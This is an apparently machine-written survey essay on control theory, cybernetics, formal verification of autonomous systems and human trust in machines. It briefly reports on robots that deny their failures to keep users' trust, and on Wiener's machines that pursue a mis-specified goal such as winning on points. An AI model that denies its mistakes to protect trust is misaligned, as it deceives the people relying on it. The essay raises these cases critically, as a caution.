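# Cybernetic and control-theoretic approaches to verifying autonomous systems

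## Feedback loops, autonomy and verification

Control theory, a branch of engineering and mathematics, studies how to make a process behave as intended despite outside disturbances. Cybernetics, a related field named in the 1940s, studies control and communication in machines and living things. Both fields describe systems that act, sense the result and act again, and they do so precisely enough that an engineer can sometimes prove how a system will behave before anyone switches it on. Driverless cars, drones and software agents use these feedback loops, but they also make choices that no person reviews at the time. Verifying an autonomous system means establishing that its feedback loops and its choices meet stated requirements.

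### Once round the loop

A house heated by a furnace with a thermostat contains every part of a feedback loop. The house is the plant, the thing being controlled. Its state is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how it evolves. In the simplest model, the state is just the indoor temperature. A sensor measures that temperature, and the controller compares the reading with the setting on the dial and switches the furnace on or off. The furnace is the actuator, the device that acts on the plant. Heat leaking out through the walls is a disturbance, an influence on the plant that the controller does not set. The plant and controller form a closed loop because the results of each action are fed back to the controller.

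Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, follows such a house through a morning. It is 50°F outside and the thermostat stands at 55°F until six o'clock, when the setting rises to 65°F. The reading is now too low, so the furnace lights and supplies heat faster than the house loses it. The room warms to slightly above 65°F, the furnace cuts out, the room cools to slightly below, and the furnace lights again. (The chapter counts the furnace as part of the plant. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois keep the word for the system being controlled and list actuators separately, which makes it easier to say what failed.)

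A heater on a timer is an open-loop system. It burns for the same hour whether the room is freezing or already warm, because no measurement reaches the controller. Pearson's chapter puts numbers on the difference with a car's cruise control. Near 65 mph, one extra degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% uphill grade costs 5 mph, so for a throttle angle $u$ and a grade of $w$ percent the speed is

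$$y = 10u - 5w.$$

An open-loop controller given a desired speed $r$ sets $u = r/10$ and ignores the speedometer. The speed is then $r - 5w$: exactly 65 mph on the flat, but 60 mph on a 1% grade, an error of 7.69%. A closed-loop controller sets the throttle in proportion to the shortfall, $u = 10(r - y)$, and substituting this into the equation for the car gives

$$y = \tfrac{100}{101}\,r - \tfrac{5}{101}\,w.$$

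The same hill now slows the car by a twentieth of a mile per hour, or 0.0769%. A small drawback is that the car settles at 64.4 mph on flat road, because this controller would close the throttle if the car reached the set speed. Designers commonly compensate by raising the setting a little.

Feedback also reduces the effect of errors in the designer's model of the plant. If the engine is weaker than the designer believed and a degree of throttle adds only 9 mph, the open-loop car drops to 58.5 mph on the flat, while the closed-loop car slows by less than 0.1 mph.

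This arithmetic leaves out the time a car takes to respond. With delays in the loop, a strong correction can arrive late, overshoot, and provoke a larger correction the other way. This happens in a public-address system that squeals when the volume is too high. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of another textbook's opening chapter, lists robustness to uncertainty as a benefit of feedback, and instability and the spread of sensor noise as drawbacks. Control engineers therefore first ask whether a loop is stable, meaning that bounded disturbances produce bounded errors.

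### From governors to cybernetics

Engineers built feedback devices long before they had a theory of them. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, traces the idea back to the water clocks and level regulators of the ancient world. James Watt patented a governor for steam engines in 1788. According to slides from the University of Illinois, more than 75,000 governors existed by 1868, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published the first theoretical study of them. By then it was becoming clear that feedback systems were prone to instability. Towards the end of the century, Routh in England and Hurwitz in Switzerland independently derived a stability criterion, which determines from a system's equations whether it will settle. Further slides from the University of Illinois cover the Sperry company's autopilot of 1912 and the feedback amplifier that Harold Black developed at Bell Labs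 in 1927 to reduce distortion on long-distance telephone lines.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener came to the subject through anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to arrive, so the gun has to point at where the aircraft will be, and Wiener (1961), in *Cybernetics*, a book whose first edition dates from 1948, describes working on the prediction problem with Julian Bigelow during the Second World War. Their early predictors had an awkward property: the better they followed smooth flight, the more easily small irregularities threw them into oscillation. Which predictor was best depended on the statistics of the path, and once the two men assumed those statistics they could derive the best one explicitly. The result was exact, but relative to the assumption. (The special apparatus turned out not to be worth building for anti-aircraft fire, though the mathematics found other uses.)

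Wiener and Bigelow suspected that people control their limbs by feedback. If so, a faulty loop should make a person overshoot and oscillate, so they asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness did this to a patient reaching for a pencil. Rosenblueth named purpose tremor, which is often associated with injury to the cerebellum. In 1947 the group named the field cybernetics, after the Greek word for steersman. "Governor" comes from the same word, and the name was partly a tribute to Maxwell's work on governors.

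The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made cybernetics independent of physics. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) presents it as a theory of machines that treats "not things but ways of behaving", whether the machine is electronic, neural or economic. Ashby typically asks what behaviours a machine could possibly produce, where an older approach would ask what it will do here and now. Formal verification starts from Ashby's question, and control engineering supplied much of the mathematics for answering it. Åström and Kumar (2014), in *Control*, call control the first systems discipline because it cut across aeronautical, chemical, civil, electrical and mechanical engineering.

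### Automatic, adaptive and autonomous

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues distinguish automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems by how they arrive at an action. An automatic system runs through prescribed activities, and any options it has are generally fixed in advance. An adaptive system adjusts what it does in response to feedback from its environment, and their example is an ordinary feedback controller. The cruise control above is therefore adaptive in their sense, although control engineers usually reserve the term for a controller that also retunes itself. An autonomous system decides what to do from its own current picture of the situation, and its decisions depend on its goals and beliefs as well as incoming signals.

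When the same situation keeps recurring, an adaptive system responds the same way every time, though it may recognise the situation faster. An autonomous system may eventually respond differently, for instance because it has classed its sensors as inaccurate and stopped acting on their readings.

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish automated from autonomous systems by their environment. A robot in an assembly plant may operate independently and even intelligently, but they class it as automated because its surroundings are so strictly controlled that engineers can predict all its behaviour, including its decisions. The two distinctions can classify the same machine differently, but they have much the same consequences for verification. Fisher (2021) explains why in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. In a predictable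 and known environment, designers can list every decision that might come up and code the answers beforehand. When they can't complete the list, the machine has to work out answers itself, and engineers have to check the process that produces them.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) points out that approaches to certification often assume a finite set of hazards that can all be identified beforehand and remain unchanged over the system's life. Engineers can then address each hazard in turn. An open environment undermines the first two assumptions, and a component that learns in service undermines the third, since it can acquire behaviour that nobody examined. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) adds that new categories of autonomous system often lack clear requirements to verify them against.

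An autonomous system's reasons for acting matter too. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong value for the speed limit with one that speeds because it has computed that this is the only way to avoid an accident. A regulator may well want to distinguish the two cases, but a requirement about speed alone cannot do so, because both cars could have identical speed records.

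### The functions an autonomous system combines

In *Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2018) divides autonomy into five functions. Perception extracts relevant information from raw signals, and reflection builds and updates a model of the environment. Goal management chooses among possible goals, and planning works out how to achieve the chosen ones. Self-adaptation adjusts the goals and the planning when circumstances change. A person can take over any of these functions, so a system can be autonomous in some respects and assisted in others. Sifakis develops this account by comparing five machines.

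| Machine | Surroundings | How it arrives at an action |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A room and a heater | A fixed rule that switches between on and off |
| Train shuttle | Cars, equipment, passengers | Usually a fixed controller for safety, with other commands computed on the move |
| Chess robot | A board and an opponent, seen in still images | A choice among strategies, helped by stored patterns |
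| Soccer robot | Moving players and a ball, seen in video | Plans computed against the clock, under fixed rules |
| Driverless car | A changing number of vehicles and obstacles, seen through several types of sensor | Plans computed against the clock, under traffic rules that are hard to formalise |

On this account, the thermostat is automated and not autonomous because its goals are fixed, its controller is explicit, and its readings need no interpretation. In practice, though, a thermostat's readings can need interpretation. Pearson's chapter describes a thermostat beside a fire in a living room. It reads a comfortable 68°F while somebody in the study is cold.

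Exhaustive methods can handle a thermostat but not a driverless car, whose environment is far too complex. Sifakis represents the environment as a graph of states joined by arrows, some of which the machine can trigger and some of which happen by themselves. A sound plan is a part of this graph that excludes the bad state, has no uncontrollable arrows leading out of it, and contains a way for the machine to reach its target. If the graph is finite, an algorithm can compute a controller containing every plan that meets the goals. If it is infinite or very complex, no such explicit controller is available and there is no theoretical guarantee that a plan exists. In practice, the machine then repeatedly plans a limited distance ahead.

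### Proof, testing and simulation

Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements. Formal verification does this by mathematical proof, using a specification that states precisely what the system must or must not do. Model checking, which Fisher, Collins and colleagues call the most popular form, checks all possible executions of the system against the specification, usually automatically.

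A thermostat is simple enough to verify by hand. Suppose the controller turns the furnace on when the temperature falls to 64°F, turns it off when the temperature reaches 66°F, and otherwise leaves it alone. Suppose also that the house always warms with the furnace on and always cools with it off, and that sensing and switching take no time. The specification is that a temperature that starts between 64°F and 66°F stays in that range. The house could violate this only by warming past 66°F with the furnace off or cooling below 64°F with the furnace on, and the assumptions rule out both. Control theorists call this range an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. The argument covers infinitely many possible temperature histories without testing any of them.

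A test runs the real system and records what happens. A simulation replaces the system with a model, so engineers can try far more situations, including dangerous ones. Neither method gives certainty about runs that nobody tried. Applying formal methods to logs has the same limit. Fisher and colleagues note that a model extracted from recorded executions supports conclusions only about those executions.

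The gap is very large for rare failures. Aviation standards typically require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The gap is smaller for road vehicles. Leahy and colleagues use the example of a limit of one accident per million hours of driving, and observe that gathering the statistics on real roads would require driving unverified cars for a long time.

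One advantage of testing over proof is that it exercises the real machine, including whatever the model left out. If someone opens a window on a freezing night, for example, a house proven to stay at or above 64°F can fall below that temperature even with the furnace burning. The proof, though free of errors, no longer applies because the open window violates its assumptions. Fisher, Collins and colleagues hold that no finite description can capture the real world accurately, so the abstraction behind a proof is likely to be wrong somewhere and will need refinement. Fisher later argued more strongly that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, that nobody knows by how much, and that even small errors can have huge effects in systems with complex feedback controllers.

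Fisher's slides give no measurements to support that last claim, and the cruise control is a counterexample, since its loop reduces a 10% error about the engine to an error of roughly 0.1% in speed. The claim is more believable for errors that no sensor in the loop detects, and for controllers trained inside a faulty model, because training fits them to the model's mistakes. Fisher recommends combining proof for the component that makes the decisions, simulation and testing for the feedback controllers, and practical trials for the whole system. Limited resources are another reason to combine methods. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said that formal verification takes so many resources that proofs about very large decision-making components are probably infeasible.

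### Model, specification and operating conditions

Any guarantee about an autonomous system depends on the model the proof describes, the specification it establishes, and the operating conditions under which the model holds.

The model used in verification often assumes better conditions than the system will meet in operation. Sifakis describes the usual practice as proving properties of "nominal" behaviour, in which the sensors and the interpretation of their signals are flawless, and then dealing separately with failures and attacks. A sound proof that a car avoids every obstacle in its model may therefore not cover a pedestrian whom the cameras missed.

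A system can meet a specification without achieving its purpose. The thermostat proof covers only the temperature at the thermostat, so it still holds when someone in the study is cold. Everyday requirements are even harder to specify precisely. Leahy and colleagues consider the instruction to stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian. It involves how a vehicle detects a person, decides what to do and carries out that decision. Engineers describe each of these stages in different terms, and a proof about one does not automatically apply to the next.

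The car industry has a standard notion of operating conditions called the operational design domain, meaning the circumstances in which a driving system is meant to function, such as the type of road, the weather, the region and the time of day. The corresponding condition for the furnace is that it produces more heat than the house loses on the worst day. Leahy and colleagues want comparable definitions for machines that work in less orderly places, such as homes. They also want methods, which they consider still missing, for telling whether a system has left its operating conditions or its model described those conditions wrongly from the start. If the house cools while the furnace is burning, somebody may have opened a window, or the furnace may never have been as powerful as the designer assumed.

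## What trust and trustworthiness mean

Verification produces evidence about a machine, but people decide whether to rely on the machine. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is how fit the system is to be relied on for a stated purpose. Either can exist without the other. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) put 22 people in a driving simulator with an automated car that could handle every incident on its route. Some took the wheel anyway, most often when a pedestrian was crossing. A driver who reads a book while a car with poor pedestrian detection drives through town makes the opposite mistake of trusting a car that is not trustworthy.

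Researchers define trust differently. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) treats it as a willingness to delegate or to accept vulnerability. Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, define it as a belief or attitude that a system helps the user reach a goal, particularly in uncertain situations. Which definition researchers use affects how they measure trust. A pilot may think highly of an autopilot and still fly by hand for practice, so a questionnaire and a log of autopilot use would indicate different levels of trust.

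### Lists of qualities

Many definitions of trustworthiness are lists. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama et al., 2023) collects the terms in use and sorts them into eight categories.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Carrying out required tasks without fault and within permitted resources |
| Reliability | Performing consistently, under stated conditions, for a stated time |
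| Robustness | Overcoming adverse conditions and adapting to repairs, changes and new settings |
| Security | Protection against malicious access, misuse or destruction |
| Compatibility | Exchanging information and sharing an environment with other systems |
| Usability | Letting users reach their goals effectively and with satisfaction |
| Regulatability | Enough transparency and verifiability to support regulation |
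| Ethics | Doing good, avoiding harm, acting fairly and preserving human decisions |

Shorter lists tend to cover one end of this table. The Trustworthy Software Foundation lists safety, reliability, availability, resilience and security, but not fairness. Thiebes and colleagues list beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. Chance and colleagues criticise that list for leaving out whether the system works. The number of qualities needed also depends on the use, since a calculator needs fewer than a system that advises doctors.

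Chance and colleagues define a trustworthiness quality as a property that stakeholders believe promotes reliance on a system or enables its adoption. This definition makes trustworthiness partly a matter of trust, because a soothing voice can promote reliance on a car without making it safer. Their assessment process avoids this problem by judging the system against standards, but it needs suitable standards to exist.

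Functionality and reliability are the easiest qualities to specify, because a statement such as "never enters a failure mode", "eventually reaches its goal" or "fails less than once in a million hours" is either true or false of a model. Transparency can also be specified, and the IEEE P7001 standard sets measurable, testable levels of it for five groups of stakeholders. Fairness and beneficence are hard to specify. Chance and colleagues describe the methods and metrics for assessing them as an open challenge, and list adaptability, cooperation and fairness among the areas that still need standards.

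Road rules fall somewhere in between. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should return to the left promptly after overtaking, without cutting in. A driving examiner can recognise cutting in, but a formal specification needs distances and speeds, and the right figures depend on what the other driver does.

A narrow enough definition can be completely precise. Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, consider cars at a junction that exchange reports about whether a pedestrian is present. Each car $s$ has measurable attributes $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_d$, such as the quality of its distance and viewing angle, and car $s$ trusts car $s'$ if

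$$\gamma'_i \ge \gamma_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

If one car is closer and another has the better angle, neither outranks the other. The definition is easy to compute, but it only compares machines with each other, so the best-placed car at the junction counts as the most trustworthy even if every car there has bad cameras.

### Reliability and beneficiality

Mousavi and colleagues, who work on verifiability in a UK research programme, divide trustworthiness into reliability, which is whether a system works, and beneficiality, which is whether its decisions benefit us. Beneficiality therefore concerns why a system acts as well as what it does. They use the robot in *The Terminator* to argue that beneficiality can matter more, since people would prefer a machine that means to harm them to be unreliable. They also mention real systems that covertly pollute more than the law allows.

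The pollution case shows that calling software beneficial requires saying whom it benefits. Software that hides a car's emissions may benefit the manufacturer, and perhaps the driver, while harming everyone who breathes the exhaust. Asking what software intends is also awkward. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) notes that ability, one of the usual grounds for trusting a person, applies fairly well to software, while benevolence and integrity apply poorly.

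If a machine stores its goals explicitly, a verifier can avoid part of this difficulty by checking which goals lead to which choices. But the check covers only the goals that someone wrote down, which may be the wrong ones.

### Wiener's warning about purpose

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that, contrary to common belief, more can come out of a machine than its makers put in. Checkers programs already learned from past games and could outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Such a machine may pursue its purpose in ways nobody foresaw, so any error in the purpose matters more.

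Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. A proof that the factory maximised output would be correct but would not prevent the bankruptcy. Wiener applied the same reasoning to a machine trained on war games. If the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

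Wiener's warning applies to machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene in time. With such machines, he wrote, we had better be sure that their purpose is the one we really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Human supervision is a feedback loop, and Wiener compared a badly informed supervisor to a patient with ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand up without signals about the position of the body. An off switch is similarly little use to a supervisor who learns too late that it should be pressed. A mistake in a machine's stated purpose is therefore easier to correct in time when the machine is slower or its effects show sooner.

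### The ethical regulator theorem

Sixty years later, Mick Ashby tried to list everything that a machine needs in order to act both effectively and ethically. (He is not the W. Ross Ashby of the 1950s, but he builds on the older Ashby's work.) His *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020) gives nine conditions for a regulator, the cybernetic word for a controller:

1. Purpose: goals in an unambiguous order of priority.
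2. Truth: reliable information about what is happening and what has already happened.
3. Variety: enough different actions to match the disturbances it may face.
4. Predictability: models accurate enough to rank those actions by their likely results.
5. Intelligence: the ability to make an informed choice among them.
6. Influence: a way for the chosen action to reach the plant.
7. Ethics: rules in an unambiguous order of priority, which can veto any action.
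8. Integrity of all subsystems, including resistance to tampering.
9. Transparency: the ability to prove afterwards that the regulator acted ethically.

The first six are meant to be necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be effective, and all nine for it to be ethical as well. Mick Ashby expresses effectiveness as the product of the first six, each scored from 0 to 1, so a score near zero on any one brings the product near zero. For an ethical regulator, he replaces the variety term with variety minus ethics, because ethical rules remove options. He adds that nobody can calculate meaningful values for these terms, so the formula serves as a reminder that a serious weakness in any one of them can make the regulator fail.

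Mick Ashby's ethical regulator theorem is a checklist rather than a mathematical theorem. To prove that each condition is necessary, he asks the reader to imagine a regulator without it and calls the answer "rather obvious". To show that the nine conditions are sufficient, he reports that no system he has considered needed a tenth. He offers to add one if somebody finds it, whereas a single counterexample would disprove a mathematical claim of sufficiency. In an earlier cybernetic theorem, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby define regulation using a set $Z$ of all events that may occur and a subset $G$ of good ones, which gives them a formal claim to prove.

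The paper also contradicts its claim that the nine conditions are sufficient to guarantee ethical behaviour. It later allows that a system meeting all of them will sometimes break an ethical rule, for instance because a neural network has mistaken a boy leading a cow for a calf leading a man. The conditions also do not settle which rules are good. Mick Ashby ties "ethical" to the laws of a jurisdiction and accepts that a law-abiding machine might obey evil laws. Meeting all nine conditions would therefore not establish beneficiality.

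It has some merit as a checklist. For each of the nine conditions, evaluators consider how a system could fail, how to improve it and whether it is adequate, which makes 27 questions. Mick Ashby discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people. An evaluator working through the condition about truth would have had to consider what happens when that sensor is wrong.

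### Trust as a changing state

Control theorists can treat trust in the same way as the temperature of a house, as a state that changes in response to inputs. Sheng and colleagues use about the simplest possible equation. If $u_t$ is a person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7 before an incident on the road, trust afterwards is

$$u_{t+1} = \alpha u_t + \beta + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the type of incident, whether the car handled it and whether the person took over. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.6$, for example, trust that starts at 4 rises on average to 4.2, then 4.38, and levels off at 6. They fitted the model to answers from 100 people who watched driving videos online. Trust was more likely to rise when the viewer left the car in control.

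Failures usually change trust more than successes do. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, gave 75 people 40 memory tests each. In each test, participants picked the picture they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and chose again. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. On average, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points.

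Those averages imply that an aid has to be right roughly three times in four for trust in it to hold steady. The final ratings are consistent with this, at 56.6 for the 70% aid and 73.8 and 81.6 for the better ones. The asymmetry is smaller in other tasks. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a ratio of about 1.5.

People also judged the aid partly by how their own decisions turned out. When participants had first chosen correctly, a wrong recommendation lowered their rating of the aid by 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 if they ignored it, though the aid had made the same kind of error in both cases.

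### Adjusting how much a machine explains

A controller cannot observe trust directly, as it can a temperature. It has to infer trust from behaviour, and engineers often model this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a model, the controller keeps a probability $b(s)$ for each possible hidden state $s$. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, it updates them by

$$b'(s') \propto p(o \mid s', a) \sum_s p(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

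The sum predicts how the action has changed the person's state, and the factor in front corrects the prediction using what the person did. The controller then picks the action with the best expected result.

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built such a controller for a simulated search for gunmen. Participants searched 15 buildings in each of three missions, and half of the buildings held gunmen. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if gunmen were present, while searching in heavy armour always took 7 seconds. A robot inspected each building first and recommended an armour, and was right 70% of the time. At low transparency, participants saw only the robot's finding and recommendation. Medium transparency added a sensor reading, and high transparency added seven thermal images that participants could check.

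The researchers analysed data from 196 of the 221 people who completed the first experiment online. They modelled trust and workload as either high or low, inferring trust from whether a person followed the advice and workload from response time. In most cases, high transparency was the setting most likely to turn high trust into low, because the images exposed the robot's mistakes. In the fitted model, people with high trust followed the advice 98% of the time and people with low trust rejected it more than 99% of the time, so "trust" here is nearly equivalent to compliance.

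Akash and colleagues then tested controllers that changed the transparency from building to building, analysing data from 100 people in one experiment and 97 in another. Constant high transparency still produced the best decisions, but people made them slowly. The controllers' results fell between those of constant high and constant low transparency in both accuracy and speed, and the designer could adjust the balance between the two by changing a weight.

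### Calibrated trust

More trust is not always better, as the armour figures show. When the robot advised light armour, gunmen were present 30% of the time, so following the advice took $3 + 0.3 \times 20 = 9$ seconds on average. Heavy armour took 7. A person who always obeyed the robot would therefore have done worse than one who ignored it and wore heavy armour every time. Always following the advice to wear light armour would save time only if that advice were right more than 80% of the time. The advice to wear heavy armour was right 70% of the time, and that was enough to make it worth following, since overriding it took 17 seconds on average. On these numbers, participants' high trust in that advice was sensible, although Akash and colleagues describe it as over-trust.

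Rewarding a controller only for trust could also teach it to deny its mistakes. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared ways for a delivery robot to respond to its failures. Long explanations were best at restoring trust, and denial was best at preventing its loss.

Trust can also be raised in subtler ways. Sheng and colleagues built a route planner that takes account of trust. Its route put an oncoming truck first and a pedestrian last, while the comparison route reversed them. The 11 people on the trust-based route generally reported more trust and took over from the car less often than the 11 on the other route, although the car was equally capable on both.

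The better target is calibrated trust, Lee and See's term for confidence that tracks a system's actual capabilities and limits. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues for it over efforts that only push trust upwards, since too much trust can lead to misuse and too little to disuse. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for AI systems, turns the idea into a signal that a controller can use:

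$$\Delta_t = \mathcal{H}_t - \mathcal{M}_t.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_t$ is an estimate of the person's trust and $\mathcal{M}_t$ is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. If the gap between them exceeds a threshold in either direction, the testbed displays a warning and sends a prompt to the language model. Designers can lower the threshold where the risks are higher. However, if $\mathcal{M}_t$ overestimates the machine's trustworthiness, the testbed will guide people towards over-trust while indicating that their trust is appropriate.

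A person's trust can also closely match a system's trustworthiness by coincidence. Someone who trusts every machine equally will eventually use one that deserves that much trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter condition from the older literature on automation, that a system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. Experimenters typically test this by making a tool better or worse and measuring whether people rely on it more or less.

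The evidence on explanations is mixed by this standard. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that trust rose with the correctness of a language model's plans, and that adding explanations made no significant difference to trust. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, concludes that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. Neither result shows that explanations failed, since an explanation that reveals flaws in a plan should lower trust.

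## What a controller must know about its environment

A machine is fit for a purpose only if it receives enough information to achieve it. For some tasks, engineers can calculate the minimum information needed, and a machine that receives less will fail however good its software is. It is harder to say whether a successful controller must also contain a model of its surroundings. If it must, a verifier could examine that model as well as the machine's behaviour.

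### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby derives the law of requisite variety in his 1956 book by counting outcomes. A disturbance occurs, the regulator responds, and the two together determine the outcome. Ashby assumes that if the regulator always gave the same response, different disturbances would lead to different outcomes. The number of possible outcomes is then at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, even if the regulator sees every disturbance perfectly before responding.

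Suppose a disturbance turns a dial to one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15 and all equally likely, and the regulator can turn it back by 0, 4, 8 or 12 positions. If the regulator always chooses the largest turn that does not go past zero, the dial ends at 0, 1, 2 or 3. No rule can leave fewer than four final positions. With 16 disturbances and only four responses, at least one response must be used for four or more disturbances, and Ashby assumes that different disturbances met with the same response lead to different outcomes.

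Entropy gives a version of the law that takes account of probabilities. The entropy of a quantity $X$ is the uncertainty about it, measured in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

Sixteen equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 4 bits, and a choice among four responses has at most 2. For someone who knows the response $R$, the disturbance $D$ and the outcome $O$ determine each other, so the remaining uncertainty about both is the same. Knowing the response can remove at most $H(R)$ bits of uncertainty about the disturbance, and therefore

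$$H(O) \ge H(O \mid R) = H(D \mid R) \ge H(D) - H(R).$$

For the dial this is $4 - 2 = 2$ bits, the entropy of four equally likely positions.

Ashby's assumption often fails, usually to the designer's benefit. A spring that returns the dial to 0 from any position corrects all 16 disturbances with a single response. Repeated action also helps, because a thermostat with only two actions can produce 1,024 different sequences in ten steps. The thermostat's target is also easier to hit than the dial's, since any temperature within a range will do.

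The law lets a verifier reject some designs without testing them. If the dial has to return to exactly 0 and the regulator has only those four turns, no software can make the design work. But a regulator with enough responses may still pick the wrong ones, and in an open environment nobody has a full list of disturbances to count.

### The value of a measurement

Ashby's law allows the regulator perfect information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated how much partial information can help. Let $X$ be the plant's state before the controller acts, $X'$ the state afterwards and $C$ the controller's choice of action. Control reduces the uncertainty about the plant by $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$. The mutual information $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. It is zero for an open-loop controller. The bound is

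$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C),$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction that open-loop control can achieve. Each bit of measurement therefore allows at most one extra bit of control.

The simplest example is a plant consisting of a single binary digit, which the controller can either leave alone or flip. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, neither action reduces the uncertainty unless the controller first reads the digit. A controller that reads the digit and flips every 1 always produces 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. If the sensor misreads one time in ten, the controller receives 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy. An action that set the digit to 0 whatever its value would need no measurement.

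Touchette and Lloyd's original proof treats the plant, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system with constant total entropy. Any reduction in the plant's entropy must then come from an increase elsewhere or from the correlation that the measurement created. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains the result more intuitively. Once a closed-loop controller has its reading, it is an open-loop controller that starts from a better-informed distribution. On average, the reading leaves $H(X) - I(X;C)$ bits of uncertainty about the state, and the action that follows can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ more.

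For this argument to work, $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ has to be the largest reduction from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a plant has four equally likely states, 0 to 3. One action sends states 0 and 1 to 0 and leaves the others alone. The other action sends states 2 and 3 to 0, state 0 to 1, and state 1 to 2. Without a measurement, either action lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A one-bit measurement that distinguishes the lower two states from the upper two lets the controller send the plant to 0 every time. This removes 2 bits, which is more than the 0.5 bits removed without a measurement plus the 1 bit measured. The correct value of $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is 1, because either action removes a whole bit when the plant is equally likely to start in each of the two states that the action sends to 0.

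A verifier can use the bound as a limit on what any controller could do with a given sensor. The bound does not measure success, because a controller can keep entropy low and still fail. For example, a car that always hits the same tree has a final position with very low entropy. Touchette and Lloyd treat limiting entropy only as a prerequisite for control.

### The data-rate theorem

An unstable plant creates new uncertainty at every step, so its controller needs a continuing supply of information. Let $x_t$ be a robot's distance from a line in metres, and let the distance double at each step unless the controller applies a correction $u_t$:

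$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t.$$

Suppose the controller knows the robot's position to within an interval one metre wide, and without new information this interval doubles in width at each step. A correction can shift the interval but cannot shrink it, so after ten steps it is 1,024 metres wide. One bit per step can identify which half of the interval contains the robot, which cancels the doubling. Two bits per step can identify the right quarter, so the interval halves at each step.

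Exactly one bit per step is too little if there are disturbances. If they add $w$ metres of uncertainty at each step and the controller receives $R$ bits, the width $L_t$ of the interval changes by

$$L_{t+1} = 2^{1-R} L_t + w.$$

At one bit the interval grows by $w$ at every step without limit. At two bits it settles at $2w$.

The data-rate theorem extends this reasoning to linear plants with several state variables. Such a plant has a set of growth factors $\lambda_i$, known as eigenvalues, and stabilising it requires

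$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i| \ge 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|.$$

A plant with growth factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 therefore needs more than 1.58 bits per step. The factor of 0.5 adds nothing because that part of the state shrinks by itself.

Researchers have proved versions of the theorem under many different assumptions. Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015) observe in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* that the threshold stays the same whether "data rate" means the size of the channel's alphabet or how often the channel carries a binary digit. According to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014), the threshold also depends on how accurately the designer knows the plant. If the channel corrupts some bits, the relevant quantity is what *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* calls anytime capacity, roughly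 the rate at which a channel can carry bits that become steadily more reliable as the receiver waits. Nonlinear plants are harder still. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that for these plants, holding the state near a point, keeping it inside a set and stabilising it from any start are fundamentally different problems.

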